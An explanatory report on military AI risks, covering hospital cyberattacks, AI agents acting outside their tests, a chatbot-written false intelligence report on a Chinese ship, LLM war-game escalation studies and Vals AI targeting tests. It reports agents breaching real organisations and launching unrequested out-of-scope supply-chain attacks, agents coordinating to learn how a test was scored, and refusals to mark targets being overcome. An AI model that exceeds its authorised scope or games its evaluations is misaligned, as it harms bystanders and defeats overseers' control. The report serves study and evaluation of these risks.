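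The evidence for extra deaths is good but not conclusive. The effect was larger in the 31 most disruptive attacks, as one would expect if losing systems caused the deaths. But the lower of the two estimates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers found no increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some patients may have been so ill that the attack hastened their deaths by only a few weeks.

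*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies, cites one study's estimate that these attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients in six years, or about one a month. It also describes a case in which hospitals near an attacked one had to take in its patients. At those nearby hospitals, the share of cardiac arrest patients who survived without serious brain damage fell from 40 per cent to 4.5 per cent. McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals overall, but an average could easily hide a change among so few patients.

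Individual deaths are harder to attribute. In 2020, a woman died after a cyber attack on a German hospital forced her ambulance to go elsewhere. News reports blamed the attack, but prosecutors concluded that the delay had not caused her death. In Britain, a 2024 attack on Synnovis, a company that runs laboratories for London hospitals, led to 170 reported incidents of patient harm and one confirmed death.

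Criminals usually attack one hospital or hospital chain at a time, and nearby hospitals take most of the patients who are turned away. A military worm could disable all of a region's hospitals at once. If the working paper's estimates applied to 20,000 patients in 100 disabled hospitals, about 150 to 240 more would die. This estimate could be too high because it is based on Medicare patients, who are older than average, or too low because the region would have no working hospitals to take patients.

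### What changes when an AI agent chooses the route

A worm's routine is fixed when its makers release it, so they can test beforehand what kinds of machines it will infect, but an AI agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. An agent ordered to disable an enemy army's supply network might find that the easiest way in is through a software company that also serves hospitals in the agent's own country, and the officers who approved the goal may not know that the company exists.

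In 2026, AI laboratories' agents repeatedly acted on systems outside their tests. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test was scored.

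Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). That incident is the closest parallel to NotPetya's infection of Rosneft, because agents built in the United States acted against US government systems. None of these incidents was a military operation, and none is known to have hurt anyone.

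The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured how often agents go beyond their orders in simulation. It looked at supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or services they trust, as NotPetya did with the accounting update. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that was then unreleased, completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2 per cent of runs without being asked to. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

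The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards for Astra, so the rate for the public version is probably lower. The institute also counted only completed attacks, so Astra's higher rate may partly reflect greater skill, if Sol tried such attacks and failed. Even the lower rate of 6.3 per cent would be too high for a military operation that used many agents. If ten agents each had an independent 6.3 per cent chance of completing an attack outside their orders, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 48 per cent. At 29.2 per cent each, it would be about 97 per cent.

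### Whether an agent could be more selective than a worm

An agent could also be safer than a worm. NotPetya couldn't distinguish an army server from a hospital's, but an agent can read the documents on a machine, work out who owns it and leave if it belongs to a hospital. An agent also doesn't have to copy itself. It could disable one server and stop, whereas a worm's makers may need thousands of infections to be sure of reaching their target.

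Malware can be selective without AI, however. Stuxnet, a worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme, did physical damage only when it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment, which its makers had described precisely in the code. It still spread far beyond Iran. The American oil company Chevron found it on its own network but said it had done no damage there. An AI agent would be most useful where nobody can describe the target precisely in advance, but its judgement is also hardest to check in those cases.

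An agent's judgement also depends on its information. An old record could assign a hospital's server to the army, much as a database listed the Minab school as a military site. Even an agent that avoided hospitals could harm patients. The attackers in the Synnovis case could have harmed the same patients without touching a hospital computer, because the hospitals depended on the laboratories. To prevent such harm, an agent would have to know which civilian services depend on each system it disables, and often the systems' owners don't know.

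A fair test would give an agent, a worm and a team of human hackers the same military goal in a copy of a realistic network. The network should contain hospitals, shared suppliers and some wrongly labelled machines, and in some runs the goal should be impossible to reach without breaking the rules. All three would operate under the safeguards that the military would really use, with every action logged, and an independent tester would compare how much civilian damage each one did. If the agent never went outside its orders in 3,000 independent runs, the same 3/n rule as for air-defence software would suggest that its true rate of doing so is below one in 1,000 in those conditions.

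No one has published a test of this kind for a military agent. The institute's simulations cover only part of the question, because they measured how often agents went out of scope but did not compare the agents with a worm. Even a good result would apply only to networks like the one tested. An enemy may also retaliate for the attack even if the agent kept to its orders.

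## A false AI-written report, and how strikes lead to retaliation

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong because a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Officials discovered this shortly before the operation was due to begin, and nobody was hurt. A boarding would have endangered the American boarding party and, if China had retaliated, any Americans within its reach.

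CNN broke the story on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relies on anonymous sources. The Pentagon and the command that supplied the original intelligence did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, so there is no official account to compare with CNN's.

### What CNN's sources said about the ship

US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii provided the original intelligence, which concerned the ship's cargo list. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about it. According to a summary of CNN's story by the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted messages, and reached the wrong conclusion about the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report,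 a format military officials trust, and sent it out.

CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may be small, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

Some parts of the story have more support than others. Four sources said the military made plans to intercept the ship, and two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said military aircraft were already in the air. The most alarming statements, that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war", both came from one person.

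Other news outlets added details when they retold the story. CNN didn't say what the ship was really carrying or where it was going, but The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* says it was taking nuclear components to Iran. The Czech broadcaster ČT24 also names Iran, and says that the ship flew a Chinese flag and that a second AI tool was involved. Summaries that stay closer to CNN's story say only that the ship was Chinese and that the analyst used AI twice, possibly the same chatbot both times.

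The ship's flag and destination affect whether a boarding would have been legal. On the high seas, a warship normally needs the flag country's permission to board a foreign merchant ship. But a country at war may stop and search a neutral ship that it reasonably suspects of carrying military goods to its enemy. That exception might have covered a ship bound for Iran, but probably not one bound for another country.

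Three Democratic senators have asked the government's internal watchdogs to investigate the incident and the Minab strike, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Two House Democrats also cited the incident in a letter about President Trump's use of chatbots and requested a briefing by November 11, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. The lawmakers cite press reports, so their letters add no evidence of what happened. The core of CNN's account is probably right because four people described the plan to intercept the ship, but only one is quoted on how close the two countries came to war.

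### How officials found the mistake

CNN identifies the people who caught the error only as officials. Shortly before the planned operation, they looked more closely at the report and found that AI had helped write it and had misidentified the cargo. It is not known why they took a closer look. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that it is unclear which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation, or whether the analyst knew about the mistake.

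The officials had time to check partly because cargo ships are slow and a boarding takes preparation. Aircraft and personnel have to get into position, and a commander can still call them back. If the plan had been a missile strike on the ship, an official who became suspicious at the same late stage might have had only minutes to stop it, or no time at all.

The analyst's second use of AI probably made the error harder to notice. Anyone reading a chatbot's raw answer knows it came from a chatbot, but in the standard format the same claim looked like an analyst's finished work. The officials learned that AI was involved only when they investigated. An analyst can also write a misleading report by hand, but has to go through the evidence again to write it, and so has another chance to compare the claim with the manifest.

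In the published account, the analyst started each step, so nothing in it suggests that an AI agent was involved. An agent could have searched the intelligence, written the report and distributed it in a single run. It could also have checked its conclusion against the manifest if its developers had built in that step.

Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* reports that, according to a source who spoke to CNN, intelligence staff had seen other "hallucinations" (inventions that a model presents as fact) since AI tools began spreading through the government. Several sources said that young analysts were especially likely to trust the tools. Some older officials, including supporters of military AI, thought the technology had put analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster.

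TechRadar reports that, according to the Pentagon, more than 1.3 million personnel used its GenAI.mil platform within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. If one prompt in a million put a false claim into a finished intelligence report, 30 million prompts would produce 30 such reports. The true rate is unknown, and many prompts probably concern budgets or emails. Nobody has reported that the analyst used GenAI.mil, but with so many users, even rare errors will occur regularly, and the public mostly hears about the errors that somebody catches.

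The government has no single standard for verifying what these tools produce. A source familiar with military policy told CNN there was "no real guidance" on how having a person in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, has been more cautious than the Pentagon's AI strategy. He told a conference that troops "have to be very careful" about how they use AI in lethal operations, according to Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026). The article, published on June 1, some time after the ship incident, does not connect his remarks to it.

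In 1993, US intelligence made a very similar mistake without a chatbot. It concluded that the Chinese container ship Yinhe was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed the ship for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found no such ingredients. China protested angrily but did not use force, which is some evidence against the claim that the 2026 operation almost started a war. But China had agreed to the search, and it would probably have reacted more strongly to armed Americans boarding a ship without its consent.

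### From a false belief to deaths among the attacker's own citizens

The United States has already launched a strike based on a false intelligence report, and the deaths of its own citizens followed. On August 4, 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese boats were attacking them. No attack took place. The crews had misread their radar and sonar, and signals intelligence analysts wrongly treated intercepted messages as confirmation.

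President Johnson ordered air strikes in response to the reported attack, which had never happened. During the strikes, the North Vietnamese killed one American pilot, Richard Sather, and captured another, Everett Alvarez. Within days, Congress authorised the use of force in Southeast Asia, and more than 58,000 Americans died in the war. The false report led to the raid in which Sather died, but it can't account for all the war's deaths, because North Vietnamese boats had really attacked one of the destroyers two days earlier and officials in Washington were already considering a wider war.

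A false belief leads to deaths on this scale only after people make several further decisions. In the case of the Chinese ship, a commander would first have had to order the boarding. The crew might then have surrendered or resisted, and someone on either side might have died. The Chinese government would have had to decide whether to protest, seize an American ship or fire on American forces, and the American government would then have faced a similar choice. Anyone in this chain could have stopped the escalation, but doing so would have become more difficult at each step, because leaders find it harder to back down once their own people have died.

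The other side also can't see how the mistake happened. Chinese leaders would have seen only that armed Americans had boarded a ship that was not carrying what the US government claimed, and might have suspected a pretext. US officials would have struggled to prove that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, because the evidence was in secret American files.

The phrase "almost started a war" can exaggerate the danger even when the danger is serious. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten such boardings kills somebody, and that one in ten of those deaths leads to fighting between the two armed forces. Each boarding would then carry a 1 per cent risk of fighting between two nuclear-armed states. Nobody should accept that risk because of a claim that an analyst could have checked against a cargo list.

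AI can raise this risk by adding false reports and by shortening the time people have to question them. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, said that the military advantages of AI become risks when speed takes precedence over verification (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*). Feng's article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in publicizing American failures, but Shen's point applies equally to China's forces. If both countries used fast AI systems to interpret each other's movements, a false report could lead one side to move its forces, and the other side would correctly detect that movement and might respond.

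### Port Shuaiba and retaliation without a targeting mistake

On March 1, 2026, the day after the war with Iran began, an Iranian drone hit a US operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six Army Reserve soldiers. It was the deadliest strike on US soldiers in the war. No published account suggests that an AI system caused the strike or the failure to stop it.

The Army has not released its investigation, but CBS reporters reviewed a heavily redacted copy of nearly 400 pages. According to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, the investigators called Iran's attacks on US bases in the opening hours the most intense sustained aerial attack on American forces since the Second World War. American and allied forces intercepted most of the incoming weapons but did not detect this drone. The investigators concluded that the military had made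 every effort to prevent deaths.

Survivors and some of the families dispute that conclusion. Soldiers said they had seen intelligence before the war that put the site on an Iranian target list, and witnesses said it was not fortified against drones. The Army had moved the unit there while sending most other troops out of Kuwait. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who survived the attack, told Congress in a whistleblower complaint that the post had "no dedicated protection" against Iranian drones.

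The mistaken strike on the Minab school does not explain the attack on Port Shuaiba the next day. Iran began attacking US bases within hours, in response to the whole campaign, and would almost certainly have retaliated even if every American missile had hit a genuine military site. A better targeting system could therefore have saved the children in Minab without making the soldiers in Kuwait any safer, because the soldiers needed shelters, drone defences or a posting farther from Iran.

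Iran's earlier retaliation had been more restrained. In January 2020, a few hours before its air defences shot down flight 752, Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq, injuring more than 100 Americans but killing none. In June 2025, it answered American strikes on its nuclear sites by firing missiles at a base in Qatar, but it gave advance warning and killed nobody. A government that wants to end a confrontation can choose a limited response, but it has less reason to do so when it faces an overwhelming air assault, as Iran did in 2026.

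The main connection with AI is therefore the size and speed of the American campaign. The Soufan Center (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Anthropic's Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles before the strikes. Software that helps a staff prepare more strikes per day lets political leaders order a larger first attack, which may provoke a larger response. But people decided to go to war, and they could have ordered a large attack without AI, as the United States did against Iraq in 1991 and 2003.

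### War games with language models

If the armed forces use language models to simulate battles, any bias towards force in those models could affect military plans. Researchers have tested for this bias by having models play governments in a crisis.

The best-known early experiment is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues. They tested five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base from OpenAI, Claude 2 from Anthropic and Llama 2 Chat from Meta. In each game, one model played all eight fictional countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. Every turn, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiations and trade agreements to invasion and nuclear attack. Another language model then described the consequences.

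Rivera and colleagues ran each model through ten games that began with no conflict, ten that began with an invasion and ten that began with a cyber attack. All five models escalated to some extent, sometimes in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. They tended to build up their armed forces even when the game began peacefully.

Nuclear attacks were rare, and were most common with GPT-4-Base, a version that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harmful answers. In one game, it gave little reason for a nuclear attack beyond having the weapons. No sensible armed force would deploy a model in that state, so its behaviour mainly shows how much the later training matters. All five models are also several generations old.

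Euronews (2026) reported in March on a preprint (a paper not yet peer-reviewed) from King's College London, in which chatbots in a war game almost always threatened to use nuclear weapons. This finding is worrying, but governments sometimes threaten force to avoid using it, and nuclear deterrence depends on such threats. A threat is most dangerous when the opponent takes it as a sign of a coming attack and strikes first, or when the leader who made it feels obliged to carry it out.

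### What a choice in a game shows about a real system

War games like these can show that a model is capable of recommending a nuclear attack and that its choices vary between identical runs. Researchers can also use them to compare models under the same conditions. If one model escalates in eight games out of ten and another in two, a military buyer has reason to be wary of the first.

The games are much weaker evidence of how often a deployed system would cause an escalation. The models were playing heads of state, whereas a model in a headquarters usually advises a staff officer. The games' designers also choose which actions are available, and any model will attack more often if it is offered several kinds of attack and no option to wait for better intelligence. The training data also includes many novels and strategy books about nuclear crises, so a model given a similar scenario may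 continue it the way those books usually do.

Another difficulty with the Rivera games is that one model plays every country. If the model tends to answer a military build-up with a larger one, every country will do the same, and the game will turn into an arms race faster than it would against a more patient opponent. The result could be realistic if rival armed forces bought similar models, but it is weaker evidence about a crisis between a model and a human government.

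A comparison with human players would help, since officers and diplomats also escalate in war games, partly because nobody dies in them. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford University's Hoover Institution and took part in the Rivera study, told Tech Brew (2024) that she was in some ways more interested in outliers, because "Putin is not like the majority of my players". An average over many games, with human or machine players, can therefore miss the opponent who matters most.

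These experiments would also have missed the problem with the Chinese ship. The chatbot had to identify some cargo, and as far as anyone has reported, nobody asked it whether to attack. A model could choose peace in every war game and still make that error. A more relevant test would give two groups of staff officers the same crisis file, with a false report in it. One group would work with the model and the other without it, and observers would record how many officers caught the false report, how long they took and what they recommended. This would measure the people and the software together, which fits the argument in Anthony King's book *AI, Automation, and War* (2025) that military AI is closely tied to the structure of the organisation that uses it. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) applies that argument to the war in Iran.

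### How better information can prevent escalation

Faster information can also stop a crisis. On November 15, 2022, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, near the border with Ukraine. A news agency, citing a US intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, whose NATO allies have promised to defend it. But within hours, American officials had data on the missile's path that made a launch from Russia unlikely. Poland and NATO soon concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile, and they did not retaliate.

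Supporters of military AI hope for more cases like this one. An agent that compared radar tracks, satellite images and shipping records within seconds could show a president that an explosion was an accident before anyone demanded a response. It could also find a possible explanation that tired advisers had missed. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggests that AI could give leaders more options to consider and make them less likely to overweight the last thing they heard. Examining those extra options would take time, so AI might improve decisions without speeding them up.

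Schneider, whose experiments with language models raised concerns about escalation, also sees uses for them in diplomacy. She told Tech Brew that a chatbot could help diplomats identify their blind spots and think about what an adversary might do. It could also prepare instructions for units that lose contact with their superiors, such as submarines, which could keep an isolated crew from assuming the worst in a crisis.

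The same Carnegie analysis warns that overconfidence in AI can encourage groupthink, for instance if an analyst hesitates to contradict a system that everyone believes to be all-knowing. In Przewodów, officials could test the first report against independent physical evidence. The officials who received the report on the Chinese ship apparently had only one document, and the intelligence behind it had already passed through a chatbot.

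Analysts could use some of the time a chatbot saves to check the original manifest, or to have a second system look for evidence against the first conclusion. Commanders would have to insist on this, especially during a war, when everyone wants the report immediately. An hour's delay would do little harm in a case like that of the ship, since a cargo vessel travels only about 20 miles in that time.

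## Tests of language models as target selectors

A war game like Rivera's shows whether a model escalates a conflict. A headquarters that uses a model for targeting also needs to know which places the model would attack, and whether it can recognise a school or an ambulance in a picture. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested the choice of targets with a list that plainly labelled each one, including a hospital, so the models did not have to identify them. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) used drone and satellite images, and the models had to identify what the images showed.

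### A simulated air war

Toby Drinkall, of the Oxford Internet Institute, adapted the software behind Rivera's games. In his scenario, a fictional country called Oceana attacks its neighbour Eastland with missiles and aircraft, and four other countries must decide whether to get involved. One language model plays all six countries for 14 turns. Each turn, it chooses up to three actions for each country from a list of 30.

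Of the 30 actions, 15 are non-violent, such as peace talks and sanctions, and 15 are strikes. Five of the strikes hit military targets, such as air bases. Another five hit dual-use targets, such as power stations and railway stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. The last five hit a refugee camp, a school, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential area. An attack on a dual-use object can be lawful if the object contributes to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage, but the attacker must still weigh the harm to civilians. An attack aimed at any of the five civilian targets would violate the principle of distinction.

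Drinkall tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Each model played 30 games, with ten set in each of three regions: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. By the time of the Vals study a year later, all three companies had released newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 and Google's Gemini 4.

To measure tolerance for civilian deaths, Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian target a fixed death toll, the average of three deadly real attacks on similar places between 2015 and 2024. A bridge counts as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. These values are rough, and the paper gives the refugee camp 86 deaths in one list and 64 in another. They are good enough to compare models with each other, and Drinkall claims no other use for them.

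| Measure | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on civilian targets per game (95% interval) | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) |
| Games with at least one such strike | about 2 in 3 | about 1 in 3 | about 1 in 6 |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per game | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Simulated deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
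| The same, turns 5–9 | 22.9 | 21.4 | 17.0 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

Over whole games, Llama's strikes caused an average of 28.4 simulated deaths each, compared with 17.6 for Gemini's. Llama also attacked civilian targets more often than Gemini, a statistically significant difference. GPT-4o's count of civilian strikes fell between the two, but with only 30 games per model, Drinkall could not distinguish it statistically from either. The region had no measurable effect on civilian strikes.

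All three models attacked places like hospitals in some games, but these strikes were a small share of their actions. Llama's civilian strikes amount to about 1.4 per cent of the 252 actions possible when six countries take three actions a turn for 14 turns. A plan that openly names a hospital as its target is also the easiest kind for a human reviewer to reject. Strikes on dual-use targets, such as railway stations, are probably the more serious problem in practice. There were 15 to 17 in an average game, with little difference between models. A reviewer cannot reject a strike on a railway station on sight, because somebody has to judge how many passengers are inside and what the army would lose.

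Civilian strikes also became more common as the games went on. The share of turns with at least one rose from 2.5 per cent in the first four turns to 25.3 per cent in the last five, when Llama's share was 47.3 per cent. The cause can't be determined from the games, though having one model play every country, as in Rivera's games, may have contributed. An agent that works on a campaign for days would spend most of its time in the later stage, so a single-question test could miss the behaviour that matters.

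Half the actions in the catalogue are strikes, which Drinkall warns may have encouraged aggression. The games also contained no random events or uncertain intelligence, though both are normal in war. No people played, so nobody knows whether a group of officers given the same catalogue would have attacked fewer hospitals.

### Drone images of a battlefield

Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates models, published its study on November 17, 2026. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov tested 14 models from eight developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Thinking Machines. They asked the models to mark targets in an image or report whether people were visible, which is the step before deciding on a strike. They did not ask for the decision itself, which models typically refuse to make.

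The main drone test used a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. Almost 200 camera views in the scene imitated those of drones that dive at a target, drop bombs or only observe. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, reports nearly 400 simulations in which a model searched such images for military targets.

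The researchers recorded how often each model marked one or more targets when they simply asked. No automated filter blocked any request. The highest published rate was 79 per cent, for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. NDTV reports rates of 78 per cent for both DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, 73 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and 71 per cent for its Claude Opus 5.5. The rate for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 was 36 per cent. The lowest published rates were for two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol at 17 per cent and GPT-6 Astra at 6 per cent, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*.

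These percentages measure how willing the models were to mark targets, so a model that marked only a tank would count the same as one that marked an ambulance. In individual frames, Opus 5.5 mistakenly drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and, in a single scene, 14 civilians. Several models marked surrendering soldiers, and Albeu reports that some marked journalists in press vests.

The examples show that such mistakes happen but not how often. The mistakes can endanger a country's own citizens because a man walking forward with his hands up may be an escaped hostage, like the three Israeli hostages who carried a white flag in Gaza City. A journalist or medic may also be a citizen, and a drone picture does not show a person's nationality.

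In another test, the models surveyed a battlefield through an observer drone and reported whether they could see people. A simulated strike followed each positive report, and the model then saw the result. Most models continued the task after seeing casualties. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted in its reasoning that an image seemed to show casualties, and again reported a person there. In one sequence, Opus 5.5 helped locate four adults, who were civilians or surrendering soldiers, and two small children before it refused to continue. It wrote that it was "troubled that I didn't stop sooner".

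The people the models reported in this test were really there, but the models mostly failed to act on the evidence that their answers were leading to deaths. A human drone operator would have had the same evidence after the first strike and could have alerted a superior. An agent in a real targeting system may never see what happens after its report unless the designers send it the damage assessment.

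### Satellite images of the school in Minab

The study's best-known result concerns the school in Minab that American missiles hit in February. The researchers used real satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025 that showed the wall between the school and the neighbouring military compound. They asked each model 32 times to identify military targets, sometimes limiting it to three targets. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, they counted a response as marking the school if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline.

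On plain requests, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials (69 per cent), double the rate of any model from another company. OpenAI's three models never marked it.

With only 32 trials, the 69 per cent has a wide margin of error. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95 per cent interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share (0.6875), n the number of trials (32) and z is 1.96. The result is 0.667 ± 0.153, or roughly 51 to 82 per cent. For a model that never marked the school, the 3/n rule used earlier for air-defence software puts the true rate below about 9 per cent. Chance can't explain the difference between Opus 5.5 and the OpenAI models.

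Both ranges apply only to this school, these photographs and these instructions. All 32 trials used the same school, so they show how consistently Opus 5.5 makes this mistake, but they can't be used to estimate how many of the world's schools it would mark. Minab may also be unusual, because reports of the strike could have been in the newest models' training data.

This consistency makes it harder to catch errors by asking a model several times. If three independent runs each had a 69 per cent chance of marking the school, a majority of them would mark it about 77 per cent of the time. Taking the majority answer helps only when a model is right more often than wrong. On a site where it is usually wrong, extra runs make the error look better confirmed, much as five reviewers who share one database entry can all approve the same wrong target.

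The OpenAI models' result of zero may mean that they recognised a school, or that they declined to mark any targets, which would protect every building in the picture equally. Vals AI found that refusals could usually be overcome, and the OpenAI models then marked the school in some trials. This suggests that reluctance to mark targets explains at least part of the result.

The result also suggests that newer pictures alone might not have saved the school. The people who approved the strike had an old database entry, whereas the models had recent photographs and, as far as the published accounts show, no false label. Opus 5.5 still marked the building in most trials. One possible reason is that asking for the military targets in a picture implies that it contains some, and a building beside a base is an obvious candidate. The model might have answered differently if the researchers had asked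 what each building was for, which is what a civilian-harm specialist would want to know. IBTimes UK notes that the study contains no evidence that Claude or any other tested model contributed to the real strike.

### What Vals did not measure, and Anthropic's response

Vals AI did not set out to measure how accurate the models were, whether their choices were lawful, or how well the models would work within US military procedures. News headlines about how often models "misidentify" civilians therefore overstate the study's findings. The researchers also had no access to the versions that companies adapt for governments, and they left out the lawyers, analysts and commanders who would normally see a target before a strike.

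General-purpose models are also too slow for many drones, which carry little computing power. UA.News' *Vals finds AI can label civilians as targets*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that the researchers consider a different use more immediate, which is to have a model label large amounts of combat video and then train a smaller, faster targeting system on the labels. If the model labeled ambulances as targets, the smaller system would learn to target them, and every drone that carried it would have the same fault.

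Anthropic called the results "not acceptable", according to NDTV. Its spokesperson Eduardo Maia Silva told TechCrunch that the examples broke the company's rules and that it bans users who do such things. He said today's models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, even in authorised settings. He also said Anthropic had begun work on more safeguards before the report came out and was expanding its testing and enforcement. A spokesperson said the study assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence in any real military operation.

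That last point is correct, but much of today's targeting software does image recognition. Bans and filters can stop a customer who breaks the rules, but they don't help when an authorised user asks a permitted question and the model draws a box around a school. To prevent that, Anthropic would have to make the model better at telling schools from barracks. The immediate danger from Claude inside the Pentagon may be small, because Anthropic's models have been removed from defence platforms, with exceptions for some intelligence work, according to a BBC report cited by NDTV. OpenAI, Google and xAI have agreements to supply models for classified use.

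The results also changed quickly from one model version to the next. In the satellite test, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked something as a target 6 per cent of the time, while Opus 5.5 did so 92 per cent of the time. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44 to 13 per cent. The researchers connect the change in Claude with a new constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, which Anthropic published in January 2026. They say it dropped an earlier emphasis on peacefulness. The timing fits, but the two Claude models differ in many other ways, and the study can't separate the constitution's effect from those differences.

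### What a useful test would add

A useful test would count both the real targets a system finds and the civilian objects it marks, because a model that refuses every request would never mark a civilian but would also find no targets. Suppose an area has 1,000 buildings, of which 20 are military, and a system classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It would find 19 of the 20 military buildings but also mark 49 civilian ones, so 72 per cent of its targets would be wrong, which the overall accuracy of 95 per cent would not show.

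The scenes should also contain the deploying country's own people. One could show an allied launcher of a type the enemy also uses, with a six-hour-old position report. Another could put foreign aid workers in a building next to a real target and mention them in only one of several files. The testers would count how often the system marks the launcher as a target, requests a newer position or finds the file about the aid workers. They would also include buildings with no information on file, to see whether the system treats the lack of records as proof that nobody is inside.

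Old intelligence needs a separate test, in which designers could give each site a correct or wrong database entry and a recent or old photograph. The Minab strike resembled the worst combination, a wrong entry with an old photograph. A good system should detect when a recent photograph conflicts with a wrong entry, and stop. Given an old photograph, it should report that the photograph is too old to verify the entry, even when the entry is correct.

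Human analysts should then work through the same files under realistic time limits, some alone and some with the model. Without this comparison, nobody can say whether a model's error rate is better or worse than that of current practice, in which people also make mistakes. DailyAI's *Modern battlefields have become a breeding ground for experimental AI weaponry* reports Bloomberg figures from 2024 or earlier: soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, and Project Maven's software did so about 60 per cent of the time, or 30 per cent in snow. That software was an image classifier rather than a language model, and the figures cover tanks, not civilians.

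Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), a more recent comparison, tested how accurately models could work out where outdoor photographs were taken. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a median error of 37 kilometres, against 151 kilometres for top players of an online geography game. The comparison is loose because the players saw different pictures and could look around in them. Although a 37-kilometre error is impressive for a guess from one photograph, it is useless for aiming a weapon, and the model placed fewer than a quarter of the photographs within one kilometre of their true location. Anthropic left locating targets on a battlefield to future research.

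The analysts who work with the model are the most important group in such a test. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, argue that evaluations should cover the whole system, including the data, the operators, the chain of command and the pace of work. A model that does well on a fixed set of questions may do much worse when staff have seconds to check each of thousands of outputs. They cite a Pentagon claim that new tools cut the time needed to check information about a target's civilian surroundings by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Nobody has verified this figure independently, and it measures only time. At that rate, a check that took an hour would take about two minutes, so the exercise should also have recorded how many schools the staff missed with and without the tools.

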